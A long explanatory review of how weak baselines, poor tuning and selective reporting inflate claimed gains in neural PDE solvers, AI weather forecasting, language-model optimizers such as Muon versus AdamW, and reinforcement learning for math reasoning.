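| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | Discontinuous Galerkin solver on a 7 × 7 grid | 7 times faster |
| Google's learned correction for coarse grids, two-dimensional flow | Up to 80 times faster | Pseudo-spectral solver | Slightly slower |
| Learned iterative solver, Poisson equation | 2 to 3 times faster | Direct solution of the linear equations | About 1,000 times slower |

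The Fourier neural operator, a neural network, represents a flow partly as a sum of waves. Its original paper reported a running time of 0.005 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for a standard solver on a 256 × 256 grid, but the standard solver was more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim used a solver that stores a curved surface in each cell and matched the network's accuracy with only 49 cells. The network was still 7 times faster, but this may partly reflect hardware, since it ran on a GPU and their solver ran on a laptop processor.

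Google's researchers compared their neural solver at equal accuracy with a finite-volume solver, which is a poor choice for a smooth flow in a simple box. A pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the whole flow as a sum of waves, was more than 80 times faster than that baseline on a GPU. Google's team later ran a similar test on its own chips and also found this method faster than a comparable neural solver.

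Many flow solvers find the pressure by solving a Poisson equation. The baseline for the learned iterative solver, from a general-purpose package, took almost 20 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid. Solving the same equations directly took 12 milliseconds.

The stronger baseline beat the neural solver in seven of the ten papers. Hakim, who has long worked on such solvers, designed the stronger baselines, so they received expert attention that the original baselines lacked. The code is public, however. The ten papers are not a random sample, so this result does not mean that 70% of all neural solvers would lose.

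Neither rule counts the time spent on generating data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim suggest reporting the number of runs needed to earn that time back:

N = (data time + training time) / (t_B × (1 − 1/s))

Suppose preparing the data and training a network take ten hours, and the network then needs 1 second per run. If the baseline takes 10 seconds per run at equal accuracy, the network is 10 times faster and recovers the ten hours after 4,000 runs. If a better baseline takes 1.2 seconds, the network is only 1.2 times faster and needs 180,000 runs to recover them.

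### Missing negative results

Researchers also tend to leave out results that make their method look bad, a pattern known as reporting bias. To measure it, McGreivy and Hakim took 400 papers that cited the Google work and kept the 232 whose abstracts mentioned how well a method had performed. Of these abstracts, 220 mentioned only positive results, none mentioned only negative results, and 12 mentioned both.

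A separate sample covered 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which the main review had left out. Such a network learns a single solution by adjusting its parameters until it satisfies the equation. Training usually takes hours or days, while a standard solver takes seconds or minutes. Only five of the 60 papers compared speeds in their abstracts, whereas 61 of the 76 papers in the main review that claimed to outperform a standard solver did.

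Selection partly explains that contrast, because a paper could enter the group of 76 only if it compared speeds. The more telling fact is that 53 of the 60 papers gave no speed comparison, even though the researchers had run a standard solver to check accuracy and so must have seen how much faster it was.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes contributing to this silence. As a graduate student, McGreivy spent weeks trying and failing to solve simple equations from plasma physics with physics-informed networks. A friend at another university had failed too. McGreivy presented the failures only on a poster at a small conference, and four years passed before anyone published a paper on how these networks fail.

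Weak baselines and selective publication make each other worse. In an invented example, 100 groups each build a neural solver, and half test it against a strong baseline and half against a weak one. The solver wins 20% of the tests against a strong baseline and 90% of the others. If only the winners publish, 10 papers appear with a strong baseline and 45 with a weak one. Every published paper reports a win, although the solvers beat a strong baseline only 20% of the time. 82% of the papers use a weak baseline, although only half of the groups did. The review's 79% therefore does not mean that 79% of researchers chose a weak baseline.

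### Objections and newer tests

The review covers only one family of problems and leaves out solid mechanics, weather, most industrial turbulence models, and inverse problems, in which researchers infer an unknown property of a system from measurements. Johannes Brandstetter, a co-author of one of the papers whose claims did not hold up in replication, acknowledged in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024) that fair comparisons are difficult and called for stronger test problems. According to McGreivy, he also argued that neural solvers might do better in complex industrial applications. Brandstetter co-founded a company that sells AI simulations, but his argument is reasonable, because a 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to simulate the air around a car.

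Huang and Stuart tested a network that predicts the pressure on a car's surface, which may be all a designer needs, without calculating the flow in the surrounding air. It was faster at the accuracy it could reach, but its errors varied a lot between designs. The largest error was for a fairly tall car with strong pressure changes over the hood. An average speedup does not measure this unreliability, which matters to a designer searching through many unusual shapes.

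Their other two tests were closer to those in the review. Stuart co-wrote the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, and one test used the same flow equations, forcing and viscosity as that paper. At equal accuracy, a modified version of the network was about ten times faster than a pseudo-spectral solver, both when the two ran on a processor core and when they ran on a GPU. This is close to McGreivy and Hakim's factor of 7 and far below the original 1,000. The remaining advantage therefore does not have to come from unequal hardware. The network did not clearly do less arithmetic than the solver, but it took one large time step in place of many small ones that have to run one after another.

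The third problem was water seeping through rock. The network was slightly faster than the standard solver on a CPU and about ten times faster still on a GPU, though the standard solver used only one CPU core. The network's error levelled off at around 0.5%. Eight times as much training data reduced it only from 0.92% to 0.49%, and at the fitted rate each further halving would take about ten times more data. The standard solver can reduce its error by using a finer grid. Huang and Stuart conclude that neural solvers do better than standard ones at low to moderate accuracy but worse at high accuracy, even when the computation used for training is ignored.

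The equal-accuracy rule also needs a reliable reference solution. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found that a network can become more accurate than the coarse solver that produced its training data. A test that treats the training data as the truth would count this improvement as an error, so both methods should be compared with a finer simulation.

Some new papers still report speedups against slow baselines. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) reports a 734-fold speedup on a model of a chemical reaction, with the network running on a GPU and the standard solver handling one case at a time on a CPU. The speedup was 72-fold when both ran on the same CPU. The paper gives both figures and acknowledges that people who run such simulations at scale would normally use a faster solver.

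### Weather forecasts

Stephan Hoyer, who led the Google team that found its own baseline too weak, called the review "a nice summary of why I moved on from [AI] for PDEs". He moved on to weather and climate, where neural networks have had much more success.

The usual baseline is the forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose model solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid with points about 9 kilometers apart. ECMWF runs the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain the forecast is.

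AI developers cannot easily weaken this baseline because they do not build it. ECMWF runs it every day for national weather services and, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), usually improves it once or twice a year. Forecasts are then checked against weather station measurements, so neither side has to supply the reference data. The equal-accuracy rule is also easy to satisfy. The AI models need much less computation, and their developers claim they are also more accurate, so running the physics model on a coarser grid would only widen the accuracy gap.

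Researchers usually score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = (average distance from members to the actual value) − ½ × (average distance between members)

If two members predict 20 and 22 degrees and the actual temperature is 21, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both predict 20, the score is 1. The score therefore penalizes an ensemble whose predictions are wrong and too close together.

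*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026) reported that Google's newest model beat ECMWF's physics ensemble by up to 40% on temperature forecasts at short lead times, at weather stations excluded from its training data. For rain, the improvement was up to 60% when measured against a satellite-based estimate also used to train the model, but only up to 10% when measured against independent rain gauges.

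The 40% figure also has a weakness. Google's model learned from station measurements how local temperatures differ from the average over a grid cell, while the physics ensemble got only a simple correction for altitude. Weather services normally use past errors to correct their raw forecasts before issuing them, a step called post-processing.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two older Google models with the physics ensemble, both raw and post-processed, on temperature forecasts over land for 2022.

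| Forecast | CRPS improvement over raw physics, 3 days ahead | Improvement in predicting record heat, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw physics ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| Post-processed physics ensemble | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The stronger baseline cuts WeatherNext 2's overall advantage from 25% to about 13%, and WeatherGen's from 17% to about 3%. The post-processed ensemble misses as few records as the AI models, but it predicts too many that never happen.

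These results contradict earlier studies in which physics models did better on extreme heat. Wessel and colleagues argue that those studies compared different kinds of forecast. Many early AI models learned to predict the average of all likely outcomes. If 30 and 38 degrees are equally likely, such a model predicts 34 and can never forecast the extreme. A single physics run produces one possible outcome, so it sometimes forecasts the record correctly. Comparing AI ensembles with physics ensembles avoids this problem.

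Predicting averages can also make an AI model look better than it is. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson et al., 2026) compared AI and physics models from several weather centers under one protocol, partly with identical starting data. Several AI models had errors about as low as those of ECMWF's physics model, and ECMWF's own AI model had even lower errors. But all the AI forecasts were too smooth at scales below about 2,000 kilometers. The Chinese weather agency's model had the lowest errors after day 7 because it smoothed out the features it could not predict.

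AI forecasts are not more accurate for every variable either. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics ensemble with its AI ensemble on wind speed at more than 9,000 stations in the second half of 2025. The raw physics forecasts were substantially better at every range up to 15 days. Post-processing removed most of the difference, but the physics forecasts remained better for the first few days. The AI model's coarser grid, with a spacing of about 30 kilometers, may partly explain this. In Google's real-time test in July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3 predicted wind about 5% better than its baselines, which included a newer version of ECMWF's AI ensemble.

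Real-time tests are especially convincing because no model can have trained on weather that has not happened yet. In 2025 ECMWF started a public contest for forecasts several weeks ahead. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes the first season's winning entry, which used machine learning to correct existing forecasts. It came first for every variable and time range, ahead of 34 other teams and physics forecasts from six government agencies, even though those forecasts had been corrected for known biases.

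## Faster optimizers for training language models

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. An optimizer is the rule for making those adjustments. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and many papers have reported rivals that train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. Most of that speedup disappeared when researchers tuned AdamW properly, but some of it returned when others found that the rivals had also been run with poor settings.

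### How AdamW and Muon adjust the weights

During training, a model reads batches of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is a score that falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Each weight has a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. AdamW does more:

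m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

w_(t+1) = w_t − η m_t / (√v_t + ε) − ηλ w_t

Here w_t is a weight at step t and g_t is its gradient. m_t is a running average of recent gradients and v_t a running average of their squares, while β₁ and β₂ set how far back the averages reach. η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. (The full rule also corrects both averages during the first steps.)

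Dividing by √v_t cancels the size of the gradient, so a weight with a steady gradient of 10 and one with a steady 0.1 both move by about η per step. If a gradient keeps flipping between 10 and −10, the positive and negative values nearly cancel in the average m_t, and with β₁ = 0.9 the weight moves only about a twentieth as far per step.

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices. AdamW handles each weight separately, while Muon, which appeared in 2024, works on whole matrices. Muon keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix and splits it into patterns, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe the patterns and Σ holds their strengths, called singular values. It then sets all the strengths to 1 and uses UVᵀ as the direction of its step.

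Suppose M has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This is the sum of a pattern of strength 10, which pushes all four weights the same way, and a pattern of strength 0.1, which pushes the two diagonal weights one way and the other two the opposite way. If these gradients stay steady, AdamW moves all four weights equally, so the weak pattern vanishes from its step. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains both patterns at equal strength.

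Finding singular values exactly is slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and then applies several rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round turns a singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Further rounds keep it between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1.

SOAP, another matrix-based rival, rotates the gradient matrix so that its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies AdamW-style averaging, and rotates the result back. It needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less than AdamW because it doesn't store v_t.

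### Speedup measured in training data

An optimizer's speedup usually means the amount of training data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the optimizer needs. If Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) lists data as one of five budgets for comparing optimizers, along with gradient evaluations, arithmetic, running time and memory. A method that uses 20% fewer tokens but makes each step 5% slower reduces running time by less than 20%.

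This measure is very sensitive to small differences in loss. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that loss may be proportional to computation raised to a power of only −0.05. A 2% change in loss then corresponds to a change of about 40% in computation (2% / 0.05). If poor settings leave AdamW's loss 2% too high, another optimizer that is no better can appear about 1.4 times faster.

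### The benchmark that tuned AdamW

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study presented at ICLR 2026, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. Four of them use matrices (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion), and the other six are NAdamW, MARS, Cautious, Lion, Adam-mini and Sophia. The researchers trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter.

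They searched for each optimizer's settings in three phases:

1. In six combinations of model size and data, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this until nothing improved.
2. They identified the settings whose best value changed with scale and tuned only those in six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the 12 best values of each such setting, h = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β, where N is the model size and D the amount of data. They used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

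In one AdamW search, a longer warmup (the initial period when the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By Qiu's rule, even this 1.1% reduction is worth about a fifth of the computation.

Several optimizer papers used a training recipe from GPT-3 as their AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. This is as large as the speedup over AdamW claimed for Sophia, MARS, Cautious and several other optimizers.

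No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline. On models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast, and the others less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times. It did not improve results on tests of reading and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. Wen and colleagues predicted from the shrinking speedup that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

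SOAP's developers, who tuned their baseline separately, claimed a 1.4-fold speedup, one of the claims closest to the benchmark's result. Tuning alone isn't always enough. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

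Comparing optimizers with identical settings can be unfair. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them.

### Why rankings flip before training ends

Developers usually keep the learning rate high for much of a run and then lower it almost to zero. While the rate is high, each step overshoots a little, and the weights jitter around better values. This jitter adds to the loss and fades only as the learning rate falls. A comparison of optimizers in the middle of a run therefore reflects both the progress each has made and the jitter that will later fade.

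In an invented example, optimizer A has a loss of 3.40 halfway through training, including 0.10 from jitter, while optimizer B has a loss of 3.42, including 0.15 from jitter. A is ahead at this point, but if the only further change were the loss of jitter, B would finish ahead, at 3.27 against 3.30. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell. They also found that changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster early on and then level off too soon. They recommend comparing only the final models from runs that have completed their schedule.

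### A second benchmark with a different winner

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) reported a different ranking in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, AdEMAMix came first and MARS second, well ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS corrects the gradient to reduce its noise. Neither treats the gradient as a matrix the way Muon does.

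The two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest, because Wen's group did not test AdEMAMix. But they disagree about MARS, which was slower than Muon in Wen's tests. Wen's group attributes the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov's most heavily tuned experiments used small batches, whose noisy gradients should favor methods that reduce noise, such as MARS. However, Semenov's group found that MARS did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones, placing second at a million tokens per batch, within the range Wen's group used.

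Tuning is a better explanation. Semenov's group reused many settings from smaller models or shorter runs, and used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 on larger models. Wen's group generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for models with 520 million parameters, and tuned a separate learning rate for Muon's matrices. When Semenov's group tested five learning rates on a small model, both SOAP and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have been better.

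Weight decay also mattered. The original Muon does not apply it to the matrices, and it lost to AdamW in small-batch tests by Semenov and colleagues. A version that does apply it was the best optimizer on the shortest runs. They also found that SOAP's advantage over AdamW depended on the setup. AdamW beat SOAP on a 583-million-parameter model when weight decay was higher and the learning rate fell further by the end.

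### The challengers' settings at larger scale

Tuning a large model directly usually takes too much compute, so developers tune a small one and use a formula to adjust the settings for the large one. Qiu and colleagues argue that the speedup from the Muon optimizer shrank in earlier studies because those studies used formulas that did not suit Muon.

The correct formula for adjusting the learning rate as a model gets wider depends on the optimizer. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, AdamW's learning rate should be proportional to 1/d_in, and Muon's to √(d_out/d_in). If a model becomes four times wider, AdamW's learning rate should fall to a quarter, but Muon's should stay the same for most matrices because d_in and d_out grow together.

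This affects weight decay too, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the product ηλ. Qiu's group found that this product should be inversely proportional to width for all the optimizers they tested. AdamW's learning rate already falls as width grows, which lowers the product automatically, but Muon's stays the same, so the developer has to reduce λ instead. Leaving λ unchanged in the four-times-wider model makes Muon's weight decay four times too strong.

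Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters and used these formulas to scale the settings up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (an older matrix method) were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. When the researchers scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times. They had also scaled AdamW correctly, and halving or doubling the learning rate or weight decay on larger models did not improve the result for any of the four optimizers.

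This could explain the shrinkage in Wen's benchmark. In the benchmark's second phase, Wen's group retuned AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but retuned only the learning rate for Muon. The group also ran its full check of the predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW but not for Muon. However, the two studies also differ in batch size, training text, and other ways, so weight decay may not account for the whole difference.

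Several of the same researchers later found more evidence that weight decay was part of the problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) note that many matrices in a modern language model can grow or shrink as a whole with little effect on the output. The output depends mainly on each matrix's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its entries. A step of a given length turns a matrix half as far if the matrix is twice as large. Weight decay limits the size of the matrix, so it indirectly controls how fast the direction changes. Their method, Hyperball, controls that speed directly by fixing the size of both the matrix and the step.

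| Test | Parameters | Muon's speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, settings scaled for AdamW | 1.4 billion | Below 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, settings scaled for Muon | 1.4 billion | About 1.4 |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues, ordinary weight decay | 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues, Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

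At around a billion parameters, Muon with suitable settings seems to be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, so it needs about 17% to 29% less training data. Muon's promoters had claimed a twofold speedup at similar sizes.

### Muon in large models

Developers of some of the largest open models have already switched to Muon. NVIDIA reports that Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were trained with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most of the model because the model learns faster and more stably with it. AdamW still trains a few parts, including the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the layer that predicts the next token. DeepSeek also rescaled Muon's steps so that it could reuse its AdamW settings. These decisions show that Muon works at scale, but calculating its speedup would require training the same model with AdamW for comparison.

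In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, once with Muon and once with AdamW. With the same batch size, Muon's model averaged 82.5% on math tests against 79.7% for AdamW's, and the two tied at 62.2% on coding. The researchers set Muon's learning rate so that its steps had the same typical size as AdamW's, rather than tuning it separately. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect. If they are right, it probably held Muon back.

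Muon's advantage grew with batch size. Larger batches let more chips work at once, so they can shorten training even if they save no data. But one of NVIDIA's largest comparisons, on a model with 72 billion parameters, used different batch schedules for the two optimizers. Muon's batches started small and grew to twice the size of AdamW's, which did not grow. The Muon model scored higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) and lower on math (80.8% against 84.0%).

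In an independent test, *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle trained models with 4.7 billion parameters, giving both optimizers the same running time and trying five learning rates for each. AdamW completed 50,000 steps, while Muon, whose steps take longer, completed 43,000. Muon still finished with a slightly lower loss, 2.237 against 2.243. By Qiu's rule, that difference corresponds to about 5% of the computation. Muon also used 14% less data, so its speedup measured in data was very roughly 1.2.

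An optimizer that achieves lower loss in this first stage of training, called pretraining, may lose its advantage when developers fine-tune the model on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning can also make the model forget some of what it learned. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained nearly 600 models with up to 600 million parameters and ran 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on them. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the models pretrained with AdamW learned the new task better and forgot less. On a set of math questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest, half the Chinchilla amount. The result held even when the researchers chose pretraining settings for the best outcome after fine-tuning, so it does not come from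 choosing settings to minimize pretraining loss. Nobody knows yet whether it extends to models hundreds of times larger.

### What symmetric tuning requires

Symmetric tuning starts with a separate search for each optimizer over every setting that matters to it. The range has to be wide enough that the best value lies inside it and not at the edge, as it did for SOAP and Muon in Semenov's test. Each optimizer also needs the same number of trials, because the best of many trials tends to beat the best of a few.

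In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave AdamW and Muon 23 tuning trials each on very small models, then calculated how each would have done with fewer. With one randomly chosen trial, Muon's average loss over the run was 13.7% worse than its best result, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With ten trials, the gaps were 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW. Giving both optimizers the same small number of trials can therefore favor AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues add that equal numbers of trials don't guarantee that both searches cover their settings equally well.

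They also show why a benchmark should report running time. Muon won every comparison when the optimizers trained on the same amount of data, but AdamW won on both language models when they trained for the same amount of time. On these models, the optimizer accounted for 56% to 63% of training time with Muon and about 9% with AdamW. Muon's share is this high because the models are tiny and the code is unoptimized. According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation of Muon adds less than 10% to the time per step.

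At larger scales, each optimizer needs its own formula for adjusting its settings, and researchers have to check the resulting settings for both optimizers. Qiu's test of halving and doubling the settings does this with little compute. Without this check, a speedup that shrinks with model size could mean either that the rival optimizer is losing its advantage or that its settings are getting worse.

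Finally, the baseline should get any improvement that is not specific to the competing optimizer. Hyperball, for example, works with AdamW's update as well as Muon's. In a public contest to train a small model to a target loss, AdamW needed 5,625 steps and Muon with Hyperball needed 3,325, a ratio of 1.69. Adding Hyperball to AdamW cut its steps to 4,875 and the ratio to 1.47. AdamW with Hyperball finished with a slightly lower loss than Muon.

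## Reinforcement learning gains in mathematical reasoning

After pretraining, developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely. In mathematics a program can check the final answer, so the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In 2025 a series of papers reported that it greatly raised small models' math scores, sometimes with a single training problem or with no correct answers. Much of the reported gain came from starting scores that were too low.

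Most of the papers used GRPO, an algorithm that compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

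The baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning, because the claim is about what the training added. This rules out differences in size or pretraining data, but the baseline's score still depends on the test settings, and bad settings tend to hurt the baseline more than the trained model. For example, if the grading program accepts only answers inside a box, reinforcement learning soon teaches the model to use the box. The score then rises even if the model solves no more problems than before.

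### The audit of seven papers

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven popular papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Most of the disputed results involve Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. The auditors compared each paper's starting score with Qwen's official figures or with standardized tests from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers had reported starting scores far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the starting model did under proper settings.

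The table shows two of the papers' results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on several kinds of reward. *RL for Reasoning in LLMs with One Training Example* reports training the 1.5-billion-parameter version on a single problem.

| Training | Reported start | Standardized start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standardized start |
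|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reward for correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, reward for chosen wrong answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| 7B, random reward | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, reward for putting an answer in a box | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column's weakness is that it subtracts scores from two different test setups. A better setup might also have raised the score after training, in which case the original gain would be about right. To check this, both models should be tested under the same improved settings. Shao and colleagues came close to doing so when they trained and tested the 7B model with several prompts. Three of the prompts gave starting scores of 49.4, 55.8 and 63.2, but the scores after training were similar. The better prompts raised only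 the starting score, so the smaller gains in the table are more accurate.

### How test settings lower the starting score

The default prompt for Qwen2.5-Math asks for the final answer in a box. With this prompt, the grading program could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's responses, and the rest counted as wrong. If the unreadable responses had been right as often as the readable ones, the score would have been about 63% instead of 49.4%.

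Format is only part of the explanation, though. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt of Latin placeholder text that raised the untrained model's score to 68.8%, the highest of any prompt tested. The program could read 84.1% of those responses, only slightly more than before, but 82% of the readable ones were correct. Nobody has explained why this text helps.

Temperature also affects measured accuracy. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and chooses it with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the model picks it 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times as often at 0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the temperature, from 0 to 1, and saw accuracy change by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results.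 According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the audit, three of the seven papers used temperatures of 0 or 0.1, which probably lowered their baselines.

Few-shot prompts put a few solved problems before the real one to show the starting model what an answer should look like. Some of the papers tested the starting model without examples, whereas Qwen's developers had used them for the official scores. Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a starting model that gets examples with a trained model that does not. But adding examples takes almost no effort, so a method that improves reasoning should at least beat it.

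### Why random rewards raise scores

*Spurious Rewards* included a random condition in which a coin flip decided each reward. Training with these rewards still added 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Because the rewards didn't depend on what an answer contained, the increases and decreases they caused in any token's probability should cancel out on average.

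The upward and downward pushes don't cancel because GRPO clips its updates. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, the algorithm stops applying upward pushes, and once it has fallen by more than 20%, it stops applying downward ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through two cases in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. GRPO therefore always applies upward pushes to this token, but stops applying downward ones once its probability falls below 0.68. The net effect is to make likely tokens even more likely.

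Experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards produced no meaningful gain on average, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, and training shifted the model toward whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not cause this shift.

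Random rewards therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habits is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain more than two-thirds as large as the one from random rewards.

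Other models don't have this useful tendency. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues found that one-problem training often failed on other model families too.

### Weak baseline, answer format or leaked questions

The low starting score accounts for about 15 of the 21.4 points. This overlaps with the effect of learning the answer format, since rewarding the model only for boxing its answer raised its score to 63.2%, about what a good prompt would have achieved. Wu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) propose another cause, which is that Qwen had already seen the test questions during pretraining and random rewards help it recall the answers.

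To check for this, they showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part word for word for 54.6% of the questions and correctly answered 53.6% of them from the incomplete text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, Qwen reproduced the missing part of none of the questions and correctly answered only 2%. This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data.

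Evidence of the leak doesn't establish that it caused the gain from random rewards, since Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps it. To separate the possible explanations, Wu and colleagues used RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps. If mathematical strength explains the gain, random rewards should help on new problems too. If format explains it, the gain should be small and have little to do with difficulty. If memory explains it, the gain should disappear.

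Exact answers to these problems have many decimals, so the researchers replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct answer. The full formula adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.5 earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most a marginal improvement on five-step problems, which the researchers attribute to format. This improvement faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

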